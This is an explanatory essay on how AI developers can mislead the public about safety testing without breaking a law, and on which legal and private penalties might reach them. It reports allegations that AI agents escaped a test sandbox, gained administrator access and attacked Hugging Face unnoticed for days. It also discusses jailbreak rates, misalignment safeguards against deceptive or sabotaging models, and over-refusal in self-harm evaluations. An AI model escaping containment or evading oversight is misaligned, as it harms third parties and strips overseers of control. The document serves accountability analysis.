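# Penalties for AI developers that mislead the public about safety testing without breaking a law

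## What it means to mislead about safety testing without breaking a law

Companies that train and release AI models usually publish an account of how they tested each model for danger. Few readers can repeat the tests, so most trust the account. The account can mislead them even if the company has breached no statute, and it is then unclear who, if anyone, may penalise the company.

Suppose that a mid-sized developer releases a new model and writes in the accompanying document that outside experts tested whether it could help make biological weapons and found no serious concern. Everything in the document is true, but the experts had only two days with an earlier version. The developer's own staff later tested the final version and got past its safeguards in 12 of 40 attempts by simply rewording the request. The developer left that result out. A software firm reads the document, concludes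 that the model is safe for students, and builds a tutoring product on it. California's AI transparency law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not cover this model because the developer trained it with less computing power than the law's threshold. Most people would still say that the developer misled its readers, even though no one has yet been harmed.

### What developers test and what they publish

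Safety testing examines whether a model can cause or assist serious harm and whether its safeguards work. To learn the worst a model could do, testers commonly remove the safeguards and give it dangerous tasks. To learn whether the safeguards hold, they leave them on and try to get round them. Both kinds of adversarial testing are called red-teaming. A reassuring result from one is weak evidence about the other, so a reader who does not know which test the developer ran can easily draw the wrong conclusion. The testers may be the developer's own staff or an outside evaluator, which is an independent organisation that tests the developer's models or reviews its testing.

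Test results reach the public mainly through the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its testing and safeguards. Because a system card reports tests already done, a critic with access to the records can check it. A safety framework is a policy that sets out which risks the developer tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. It consists largely of promises, so a critic may have to wait for the next release to learn whether the developer meant them.

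Different readers use these documents for different decisions. A user decides whether to rely on a model's answers. A business customer decides whether to build a product on the model, often without the staff or access to test it. Investors estimate the chance of a lawsuit or a forced withdrawal. Governments judge whether they need to legislate. When California's legislature passed its transparency law, SB 53, it found that not all developers report consistently and fully enough to protect the public, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents. People who never use the model may still want to know whether it could help someone attack a power grid. A statement is material if it is likely to affect a reader's decision, so the number of hours that testers spent may be material to an insurer but not to a casual user.

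### The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024

Many of developers' promises about testing go back to two sets of pledges. One set dates from 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden administration that they would test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, according to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies also promised to publish a report on every significant new release within scope, covering their safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing.

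The pledges that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then on the market. A signatory could therefore release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without red-teaming it and still keep its pledge. For the eight companies that signed in September 2023, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead applied these pledges to models more powerful overall than the signatory's own most advanced model. This extended the pledges to companies whose models trailed the leading ones, but still left out a smaller model that a company released after its flagship.

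Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, count 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They consider it a design flaw that the commitments included no penalty for non-compliance and no way to monitor it. The average company scored 53% on their rubric, which counted only what companies had disclosed. The commitments survived the rescission of President Biden's executive order on AI. The companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but the drafters left open whether a state law such as SB 53 would count, so a developer and its critics can disagree in good faith about whether a commitment made in 2023 still applies.

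The second set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, and more had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), were more demanding than the White House pledges. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it agreed not to develop or deploy the model.

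The signatories also promised public transparency about this, except where disclosure would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The text doesn't specify who decides whether the exception applies, so in practice a company that stays silent about a test makes that decision itself.

### How an account can mislead

A misleading account is a statement or omission about safety testing that leaves a reasonable reader with a false belief, whether or not the developer intended it. It can take at least six forms (the examples are invented):

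- A false result: the developer reports that a model could not write working malware, when it could.
- A false description of the test conditions: the developer writes that testers examined the released version, when they examined an earlier one.
- Selective reporting: the developer runs ten tests and publishes the seven that came out well.
- Silence about a test not done: the developer describes its tests in English at length and omits that it ran none in any other language.
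- An unkept promise to test: the developer announces that an outside evaluator will examine every major release, then releases a model without one.
- Wording that is literally true but misleads: "we found no evidence of dangerous capabilities", writes a developer whose staff looked for one afternoon.

False statements about test results and test conditions are in principle the simplest to identify, because they can be checked against records. Test conditions are partly at issue in a pending lawsuit over an incident in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, makes the unproven allegations that OpenAI had assured the public that such sessions ran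 under strict control and constant oversight, and that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

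Selective reporting is harder to identify, because every summary leaves something out. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have a commercial incentive to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively. It also discusses "safetywashing", the practice of creating an appearance of safety through disclosures or metrics that do little to make a system safer. More detailed reporting doesn't fully solve the problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting test results, warns that a high completeness score reflects only the documentation, so the underlying test may still have been poor. A developer could fill in every field truthfully and still leave readers with far more confidence than the test justifies.

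Leaving out information misleads readers only if they had some reason to expect it. A developer that publishes nothing about its testing has told readers nothing false. But if it publishes a forty-page report on its tests and omits the one test that went badly, the report gives readers reason to think it is complete.

At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. This shows a delay, and possibly nothing worse. An unkept promise misleads from the start if the company never meant to keep it. It may also begin to mislead later, if the company abandons the plan without withdrawing the announcement.

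A true statement can also mislead, as the scope of the 2023 commitments shows. A signatory that advertised a small model with the words "we have committed to red-team our models" would be describing a real commitment, but one that did not cover that model.

### Four meanings of "no law is broken"

A developer that says it broke no law may be describing any of four situations, each with a different remedy.

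A misleading statement about safety testing may break no law because no statute covers it. In September 2025, no rulebook required developers to share their models for evaluation; they did so under voluntary pledges (Hersey, 2025, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*). A statement can also fall outside a particular law because of its subject. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A misleading claim about how a chatbot responds to distressed teenagers would ordinarily fall outside that definition, although a more general law might still apply.

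A statute may also cover this kind of statement but allow this particular one because of a threshold or an exception. SB 53 forbids a "frontier developer" to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. The term covers only developers that train, or begin to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the invented developer falls below that threshold. A further ban, on misleading statements about compliance with the developer's own framework, applies only to a "large frontier developer", one with annual revenue above $500 million together with its affiliates. Both bans exempt a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Lawmakers added this exemption when amending the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A statement must meet both conditions,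 and one based on an executive's honest but careless misreading of a table of results might well fail the second. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit.

A developer can have a legal duty not to mislead the public without facing a penalty for breaching it. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 describes the bill's civil penalty as one for large frontier developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million has the same duty not to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty as described would not apply to it. Whether another statute could penalize it is a separate question. The penalty for large developers is modest, since amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million.

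Finally, the developer may have broken the law without anyone having enforced it. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but it provides no systematic way to verify that they do, as the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A long period without enforcement is therefore poor evidence of compliance. A subpoena does not establish whether a developer broke the law either, because it only demands evidence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

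### Where the authority to penalise comes from

A regulator has only the powers that a legislature gave it, and a court can set aside a penalty that exceeds them. A company must also be able to find out in advance what the law forbids. Without these limits, officials could use safety as a pretext to fine a developer for criticising the government, and honest developers could not know which sentence in a system card might lead to a fine. Any penalty for a misleading account therefore needs a source of authority, and there are four main candidates.

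One is a general legal standard, broad enough to reach conduct that no legislator had in mind. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* explains that the FTC can sue companies over "unfair or deceptive practices". In US consumer law, a deceptive practice is a material statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. This is close to the definition of a misleading account given above, but narrower because it covers only consumers and requires materiality. California's suit against OpenAI invokes a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Attorney General has asked a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, and he will have to prove his case. If he succeeds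 on a charge of deception, the conduct will have been unlawful all along, even without a specific AI rule against it.

Penalties can also rest on consent. A company or person can agree, through membership or contract, to follow a binding code of conduct and accept penalties for breaching it. Professions use a similar power, often backed by statute, to discipline members for professional misconduct, which is conduct that falls below the profession's standard even if it is lawful. The AI developers that signed commitments in 2023 and 2024 agreed to rules, but not to have anyone judge or penalise breaches. A government can remind them of their promises, but the promises alone give it no right to fine them.

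A licence gives stronger leverage than membership of an association, because a company that loses its licence must stop the licensed activity, whereas a member can resign and carry on. In July 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed a "licensing regime for highly capable models", as Carrier Management (2023) reported, while some experts and smaller competitors worried that the cost of compliance would entrench the largest companies. A licensing authority still needs a statute to create it, and it can punish only breaches of licence conditions.

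The remaining source requires no official power. Customers, investors and outside evaluators can generally refuse to deal with a company they no longer trust, unless existing contracts or boycott law prevent it. Critics can also use public censure, a published finding that a named person or company broke a conduct code or misled the public, as long as they can support what they publish. The software firm in the example could stop using the model and tell its customers why. To recover money from the developer, it would need a term in its contract or a claim that a court would accept.

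## Establishing that a safety claim was misleading

All of these penalties depend on first showing that the developer's account of its safety testing misled readers. A critic who wrongly accuses an honest company may defame it, and a regulator who does so will probably lose in court. Any investigator, whether a journalist, watchdog group, customer or official, mainly has to compare what the developer told the public with what it actually tested.

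### The order of the inquiry

The investigator first saves the exact words of the claim, along with when and where they appeared. Developers revise their web pages, and a sentence that was true of a model in March may be false of its June update. A chief executive's post may also contain stronger claims than the system card it advertises, so the investigator must decide which statement to examine. The hypothetical developer described earlier claimed that outside experts had tested whether its model could help make biological weapons and had found no serious concern.

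The next step is to establish what a reasonable reader would take those words to mean. It is best to write this down before opening the test records, because someone who already knows about a hidden failure can easily read too much into a vague sentence. The software firm that built a tutoring product would probably have believed that the experts examined the model on sale, had enough time to find a problem, and reached conclusions that nothing known to the developer contradicted. It would have had no reason to believe that the model was harmless in every respect.

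The investigator then finds out what the developer tested, on which version, under what conditions and with which testers. Developers save many versions of a model during training, known as checkpoints, and two of them can behave quite differently. The conditions include whether the safeguards were on, what tools the model had, and how many attempts each tester made. In the example, an investigator without the power to demand records may never learn of the experts' short session with an earlier version or the staff's later success against the safeguards. The investigator can then honestly conclude only that the claim lacks support, which is a weaker finding than that it is false.

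The investigator then compares the two lists belief by belief. The experts did not examine the model on sale. Whether two days was enough is debatable, so the investigator would need a specialist's opinion. But the developer knew of a result that contradicted the reassuring message, and that alone would make the account misleading.

The gap must also be material, meaning that it would affect a customer's decision. A tutoring firm would care that rewording a request defeats the safeguards, because some of its pupils will try it. If the experts' version had differed from the final one only in the colour of a button, the claim would still have been inaccurate, but the difference would not have been material.

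The next step is to establish the developer's state of mind, because a fair penalty depends on whether the developer made an honest error, was careless or knew the claim was misleading. An editor who copies the wrong version number from a correct table has made an honest error. If nobody checked whether the experts had tested the final version, the developer was careless. If the manager who approved the document had seen the 12 failures, the developer knew. Drafts, dates and lists of who received the results are the best evidence. A developer's earlier publications can also help. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that many existing evaluation suites are limited as indicators of a model's capabilities or safety. A company that has published such a warning can't easily claim later that it didn't know a good score might mean little.

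Before publishing anything, the investigator sends the developer the specific finding and asks for an explanation. The developer might reply, for example, that its staff ran the 40 attempts with a safeguard switched off by mistake and later repeated them successfully. The investigator would then need to check the records again, so any view of the developer's state of mind should stay provisional until the reply arrives. The investigator shouldn't treat a refusal to reply as proof of the charge.

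### How true results give a false impression

The comparison is difficult because a test score depends on choices that are rarely reported alongside the headline figure. In November 2026 Anthropic published recommendations on building better safety evaluations, or "evals", and wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, a detailed document published with a coding model in February 2026, provides examples of such choices, all of which OpenAI disclosed. A shorter summary that left them out could mislead the public.

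One such choice is the metric. Testers often report "pass@k", the chance that a model succeeds at least once in k attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on 5% of single attempts therefore scores 46% on pass@12. OpenAI used pass@12 for its hacking puzzles and single attempts for a test on web applications. It counted a simulated network attack as a success if any of 16 attempts worked. These are all reasonable measures, but a reader who compares the percentages directly will draw the wrong conclusions.

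The same test result can make safeguards look strong or weak, depending on how it is reported. The UK government's AI Security Institute spent about ten hours developing a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. Given 200 attempts at each request, the jailbreak worked at least once on 77.8% of requests (a pass@200 score of 0.778). If every request was equally hard, a single attempt would have worked less than 1% of the time. A company could therefore advertise that its safeguards stopped more than 99% of attempts, while a critic could reply that a persistent attacker would succeed on 78% of requests.

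A metric can also measure the wrong thing. Ryan reports that Anthropic gives the example of the refusal rate in conversations about suicide and self-harm. A model that refuses every such conversation gets a perfect score but directs no one to human help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model rejects harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones.

The model version matters just as much. Red-teamers spent 3,526 hours testing the monitor that OpenAI built to block dangerous cyber requests. They worked with GPT-5.2 models, and OpenAI acknowledged that a newer model could change some results, though probably not significantly. The outside evaluators Apollo Research and Irregular examined a "near-final" version of GPT-5.3-Codex. A press release claiming "thousands of hours of red-teaming on GPT-5.3-Codex" would have been false, but few customers could have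 known.

Question format can change a score too. Anthropic warned that results can shift when testers replace open questions with multiple choice or rearrange the answer options. For one biology test, OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions as open ones to make them harder and more realistic, and every model it tested scored below the median expert's 42%. On another set of 350 virology questions, every model beat the median expert's 22.1%. A developer could quote only the first result and truthfully report that its model performed worse than experts. Anthropic also recommends testing longer conversations, because people often extract harmful information gradually, which a single question will miss.

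Finally, a developer can leave out the uncertainty in its results. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the web-application test and its predecessor scored 87%. OpenAI called the results comparable, but it also described the newer model's slightly greater consistency as a potential sign of dangerous capability. Because of technical problems, OpenAI ran only 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges, three times each. With about 100 runs per model, chance alone could easily produce a gap of three points. The six missing challenges matter more, because the model's score would have fallen to about 77% if it had failed them all.

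Even a well-reported test may not support the conclusion readers draw from it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed developers' published tests for biological risk and concluded that they do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. It attributed this largely to how little the tests can reveal. A developer could therefore truthfully say that its tests found no strong evidence of danger, even if its model were dangerous.

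### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex also led to a public argument, more about a promise of safeguards than about a test score. OpenAI released the model on 5 February 2026 and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman wrote that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high'". In the system card, OpenAI was more cautious, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. The difference does not affect the dispute, because OpenAI had decided to apply the High safeguards anyway.

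The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards against misalignment, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. These safeguards are supposed to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their research. Midas argued that by leaving them out OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore also California's SB 53.

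The argument depends on a table in the framework, in which OpenAI lists the risk associated with each level of capability in one column and the required safeguards in the next. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column includes protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use of the model inside the company, with no further condition. The risk column does mention a further condition, long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. According to that column, a model that can bypass OpenAI's technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to manage all other risks.

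OpenAI had already responded in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any model rated High in cybersecurity needed the safeguards. It said it had meant that they were necessary only when the model also had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy evaluations, which measure something related to the ability itself, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

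The critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Midas argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group added that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

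As Midas reads the framework, OpenAI had to have the safeguards in place once it treated the model as High and used it widely in-house. The framework does let OpenAI cite a model's lack of autonomy as one way to show that its protections against a misaligned model are sufficient. But OpenAI would have had to make this case in a formal Safeguards Report, with evidence and limitations, for its internal Safety Advisory Group to assess. It conceded in the system card that it had no robust evaluations of long-range autonomy. It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use could not prevent harm in the way such a report would require. If Midas read the framework correctly, OpenAI probably did not do what it had promised.

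On OpenAI's reading, the company needed extra safeguards only if the model had long-range autonomy. The weakness of its tests then helps OpenAI, because poor tests are less likely to detect autonomy. By contrast, OpenAI treated the model as High in hacking ability because it could not rule that level out. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards under either reading.

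The evidence on autonomy was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that its network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark from Irregular that tests planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. OpenAI's conclusion was defensible, but its published tests did not firmly establish it.

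The critics have the better reading of the text. If a company mentions a condition when it describes a risk but omits it when it lists the required safeguards, an ordinary reader has little reason to assume the condition limits those safeguards. Someone who knew only the framework could reasonably have expected the safeguards to be in place. That expectation could be material to a government deciding whether to trust voluntary promises, though perhaps not to a programmer who wanted help with code. But anyone who read the system card on release day could learn that OpenAI did not consider the safeguards mandatory and that its monitoring fell short. This disclosure counts against an intent to deceive, but it also shows that OpenAI knew about the problem and released the model without first amending the framework. An investigator could therefore defend a finding that OpenAI failed to keep a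 promise as ordinary readers would have understood it, but would need internal records to allege deliberate deception.

No regulator or court appears to have ruled publicly on the allegation. In February the California Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny any investigation. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with new laws. In it, OpenAI designates the document as its framework under California law, while the *Preparedness Framework* continues to set out the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Critics may now find it harder to argue that a breach of the *Preparedness Framework* also breaches the statute, but the promises in that framework are still public and readers can still rely on them.

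Midas returned to its complaint after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, so it is weak evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. But after the attack, OpenAI can no longer easily explain missing safeguards on its newer models by saying that they lack autonomy. By August the company was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework* (eWeek, 2026, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). In its pending lawsuit over the attack, California alleges, but has not yet proved, that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive,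 according to the Associated Press.

### Scoring companies on what they publish

Examining one promise this closely takes a great deal of reading. Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments was much broader but less detailed. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The study covered evidence up to the end of 2024.

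Scores ranged widely around the 53% average, from 13% for Apple, the last company to sign, to 83.3% for OpenAI. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy of it. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. A developer might guard its weights well but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves, and some signatories largely do not develop models. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Failing to publish a report is therefore much closer to a breach, although an investigator would still need to show that the company had released a model covered by the pledge.

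A high score needs equal caution because the study excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis. OpenAI's 83.3% shows only that it published statements matching most of the indicators, and a false statement could have earned the same point as a true one. The study is most useful to an investigator as a list of questions to send to each company.

### What a test report should contain

Readers could do much of the comparison themselves if developers reported their tests more fully. OpenAI promises in its framework to publish, for major releases, the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each main risk area and its reasons for deciding to release, with redactions where necessary. According to Ryan, Anthropic advises developers to define what they want to measure before they start, check AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty, and document the test set-up so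 that others can reproduce it. A developer that fixes its measure in advance can't try several measures and publish only the most flattering result.

A report useful for judging a safety claim would at least identify the exact version tested and state whether the safeguards were on. It would name the testers and state how long they worked, how many attempts they made and what counted as a success. It would also explain any tasks the developer dropped and disclose results that weigh against the claim. The software firm in the example could have spotted the problem from the version number alone.

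The GPT-5.3-Codex system card meets many of these requirements. OpenAI named the earlier models that red-teamers used, explained the missing challenges and reported successful jailbreaks. But the card's passage on long-range autonomy names one proxy test, TerminalBench, without giving a score or a threshold. Readers could therefore hardly check the claim on which the dispute depended.

Companies can also write promises that are easier to verify. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify what evidence would show that a company has fulfilled it, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months. If OpenAI's framework had stated which test result would establish long-range autonomy, the two sides could have argued about a test score instead of the position of a phrase in a table.

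### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Outside evaluators can check facts that readers of a system card cannot, but they usually need the developer's permission. Under its framework, OpenAI brings in third parties to test a model's capabilities or safeguards if it decides that a release warrants such testing and suitable tests are available. The developer therefore has considerable control over whether an independent account exists.

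In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot that goes further, signing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models during training and internal use. Depending on the task, they may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed and can choose what to investigate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026). Transluce will assess whether OpenAI's safety evaluations after training are adequate. It also plans to study in 2027 how the company uses the results when deciding whether to release a model, which could reveal whether a reassuring system card matched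 the internal discussion.

Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI and examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it may suggest candidates.

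Apollo will publish two reports with its own conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a further restriction that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

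These rights to explain what is missing are valuable because a reader who learns that Apollo had to remove the evidence for a conclusion can give that conclusion less weight. Without such a note, the reader might mistake a restricted review for a full one. But the permitted grounds for redaction are broad, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether OpenAI removed a passage to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

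There is also a dispute over whether the pilot keeps OpenAI's promises. In September Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. thezvi welcomes the pilot and praises the choice of evaluators, but argues that it falls short of that pledge. The terms support his argument, because evaluators need OpenAI's approval for which staff they may question, and employees normally do not. OpenAI presented the pilot as support for a different commitment, the White House accord it signed later that month, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. An investigator would have to examine the two promises separately, because the pilot could satisfy the accord and still break Altman's pledge.

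## Checking whether an existing law covers the statement

A developer that SB 53 does not cover may still have broken another law. Laws against deceiving customers and investors apply no matter how much computing power a company used. An investigator who has shown that a statement was misleading should check these laws before concluding that only private sanctions remain. Federal consumer law is the best place to start, because it covers most products sold in the United States.

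### Deception under the FTC Act

To prove deception under the Federal Trade Commission Act, the FTC must show that a statement, omission or practice was material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, so an honest error can be a deceptive practice.

The developer in the running example would have trouble defending itself on all three parts of the test, because its document gave a reasonable software firm a false belief that mattered to the firm's decision. The FTC Act has no computing threshold, so the developer's claim that it broke no law would probably be wrong.

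It is less clear whether the FTC Act covers voluntary commitments, such as those that developers made at the White House and in Seoul. The argument that it does is that customers can reasonably rely on them. If a developer announces that outside experts will test every major model and then skips the tests, a customer who believed the announcement has bought the model on a false belief. On this argument, it does not matter that the promise was voluntary. The FTC has long reasoned this way about privacy policies, which it can enforce as promises even where no law required the company to publish one.

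The argument is weakest on materiality. Few people who subscribe to a chatbot have heard of the Seoul commitments, so a breach is unlikely to have changed what they bought. A government that relied on the same promise when it decided not to legislate was misled about something far more important, but it was not acting as a consumer. The FTC would have a much stronger case if the developer had repeated the commitment in its advertising or in documents for business customers, and a weaker one if the developer had openly dropped the promise before the next release.

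Even a strong case would probably not lead to a fine. Congress generally lets the FTC seek civil penalties only when a company has broken an existing order or a specific rule, and the general ban on deception is not such a rule. A first case therefore usually ends with an order not to repeat the deception. The order still has some value, because it turns a general standard into a specific duty, and the company can be fined for breaking it. The FTC also lost its main way of recovering customers' money through the courts in 2021, when the Supreme Court decided *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*.

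The FTC opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the summer and confirmed it on 30 September 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The Indian Express, citing a person with knowledge of the inquiry, reported that the agency would examine whether the companies had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, and would probably look at harm from AI systems that escape human control. The agency took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July.

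In *Scoop*, Curi (2026) was the first to report the FTC's October subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, some marketing materials, and material about privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The agency reportedly also plans to question senior executives. The marketing materials are the most relevant to whether a company misled the public, because the FTC could compare them with the incident records and see what staff knew when the company published each claim.

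The inquiry may still end without any finding about testing claims. If an AI agent damages a consumer's property, the FTC can treat this as an unfair practice without examining what the developer said. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that companies should be liable for harm from their AI products and has objected to treating these tools as people. That position would make it harder for a company to blame its model, but it has little bearing on whether a system card was accurate. According to The Indian Express, President Trump and people close to his administration have recently pointed to agencies such as the FTC as a way to police AI companies without new regulations. If they keep to that approach, much will depend on how far the FTC is willing to extend its existing powers.

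### How California's consumer law goes further

State attorneys general can enforce their own states' consumer laws without waiting for the FTC. California's Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Each of these words supports a separate claim. An "unlawful" practice breaks some other law, a "fraudulent" practice is likely to deceive the public, and an "unfair" practice may do neither. The natural claim against a misleading account of safety testing is that it is fraudulent.

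The "unfair" branch is the closest thing in California to a law against conduct that no other law forbids. The state's Supreme Court confirmed that it can cover such conduct in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999). Lower courts have since disagreed about how to apply it in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm to customers against the usefulness of the practice, while others require the plaintiff to show that the practice goes against a policy already expressed in legislation.

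If California used this branch against the developer in the example, it could argue that SB 53 expresses a policy against misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and that the developer went against that policy even though it fell below the law's threshold. The developer could reply that lawmakers chose the threshold deliberately. *Cel-Tech* would support that reply, because the court also held that judges can't use the "unfair" branch to override the legislature's decision to permit something.

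Both sides can find support in the text of SB 53. In the findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lawmakers wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but also that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in future. They also provided that the act does not limit remedies under existing law. California has the better argument, because sparing small companies a new set of duties does not give them permission to mislead their customers.

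### California's suit against OpenAI

The most important test of this law so far is the suit that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. The suit concerns an account of how OpenAI ran its tests, and no court has yet ruled on any part of it.

According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development. It allegedly said these included sandboxes (closed test environments) strong enough to stop a model from breaking out and causing damage, and robust monitoring of its models. A reader would have concluded that OpenAI could contain a dangerous model during testing and would quickly notice if containment failed.

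The state says neither was true. It alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told the company days later. It also alleges that agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California says this is more than the company has disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

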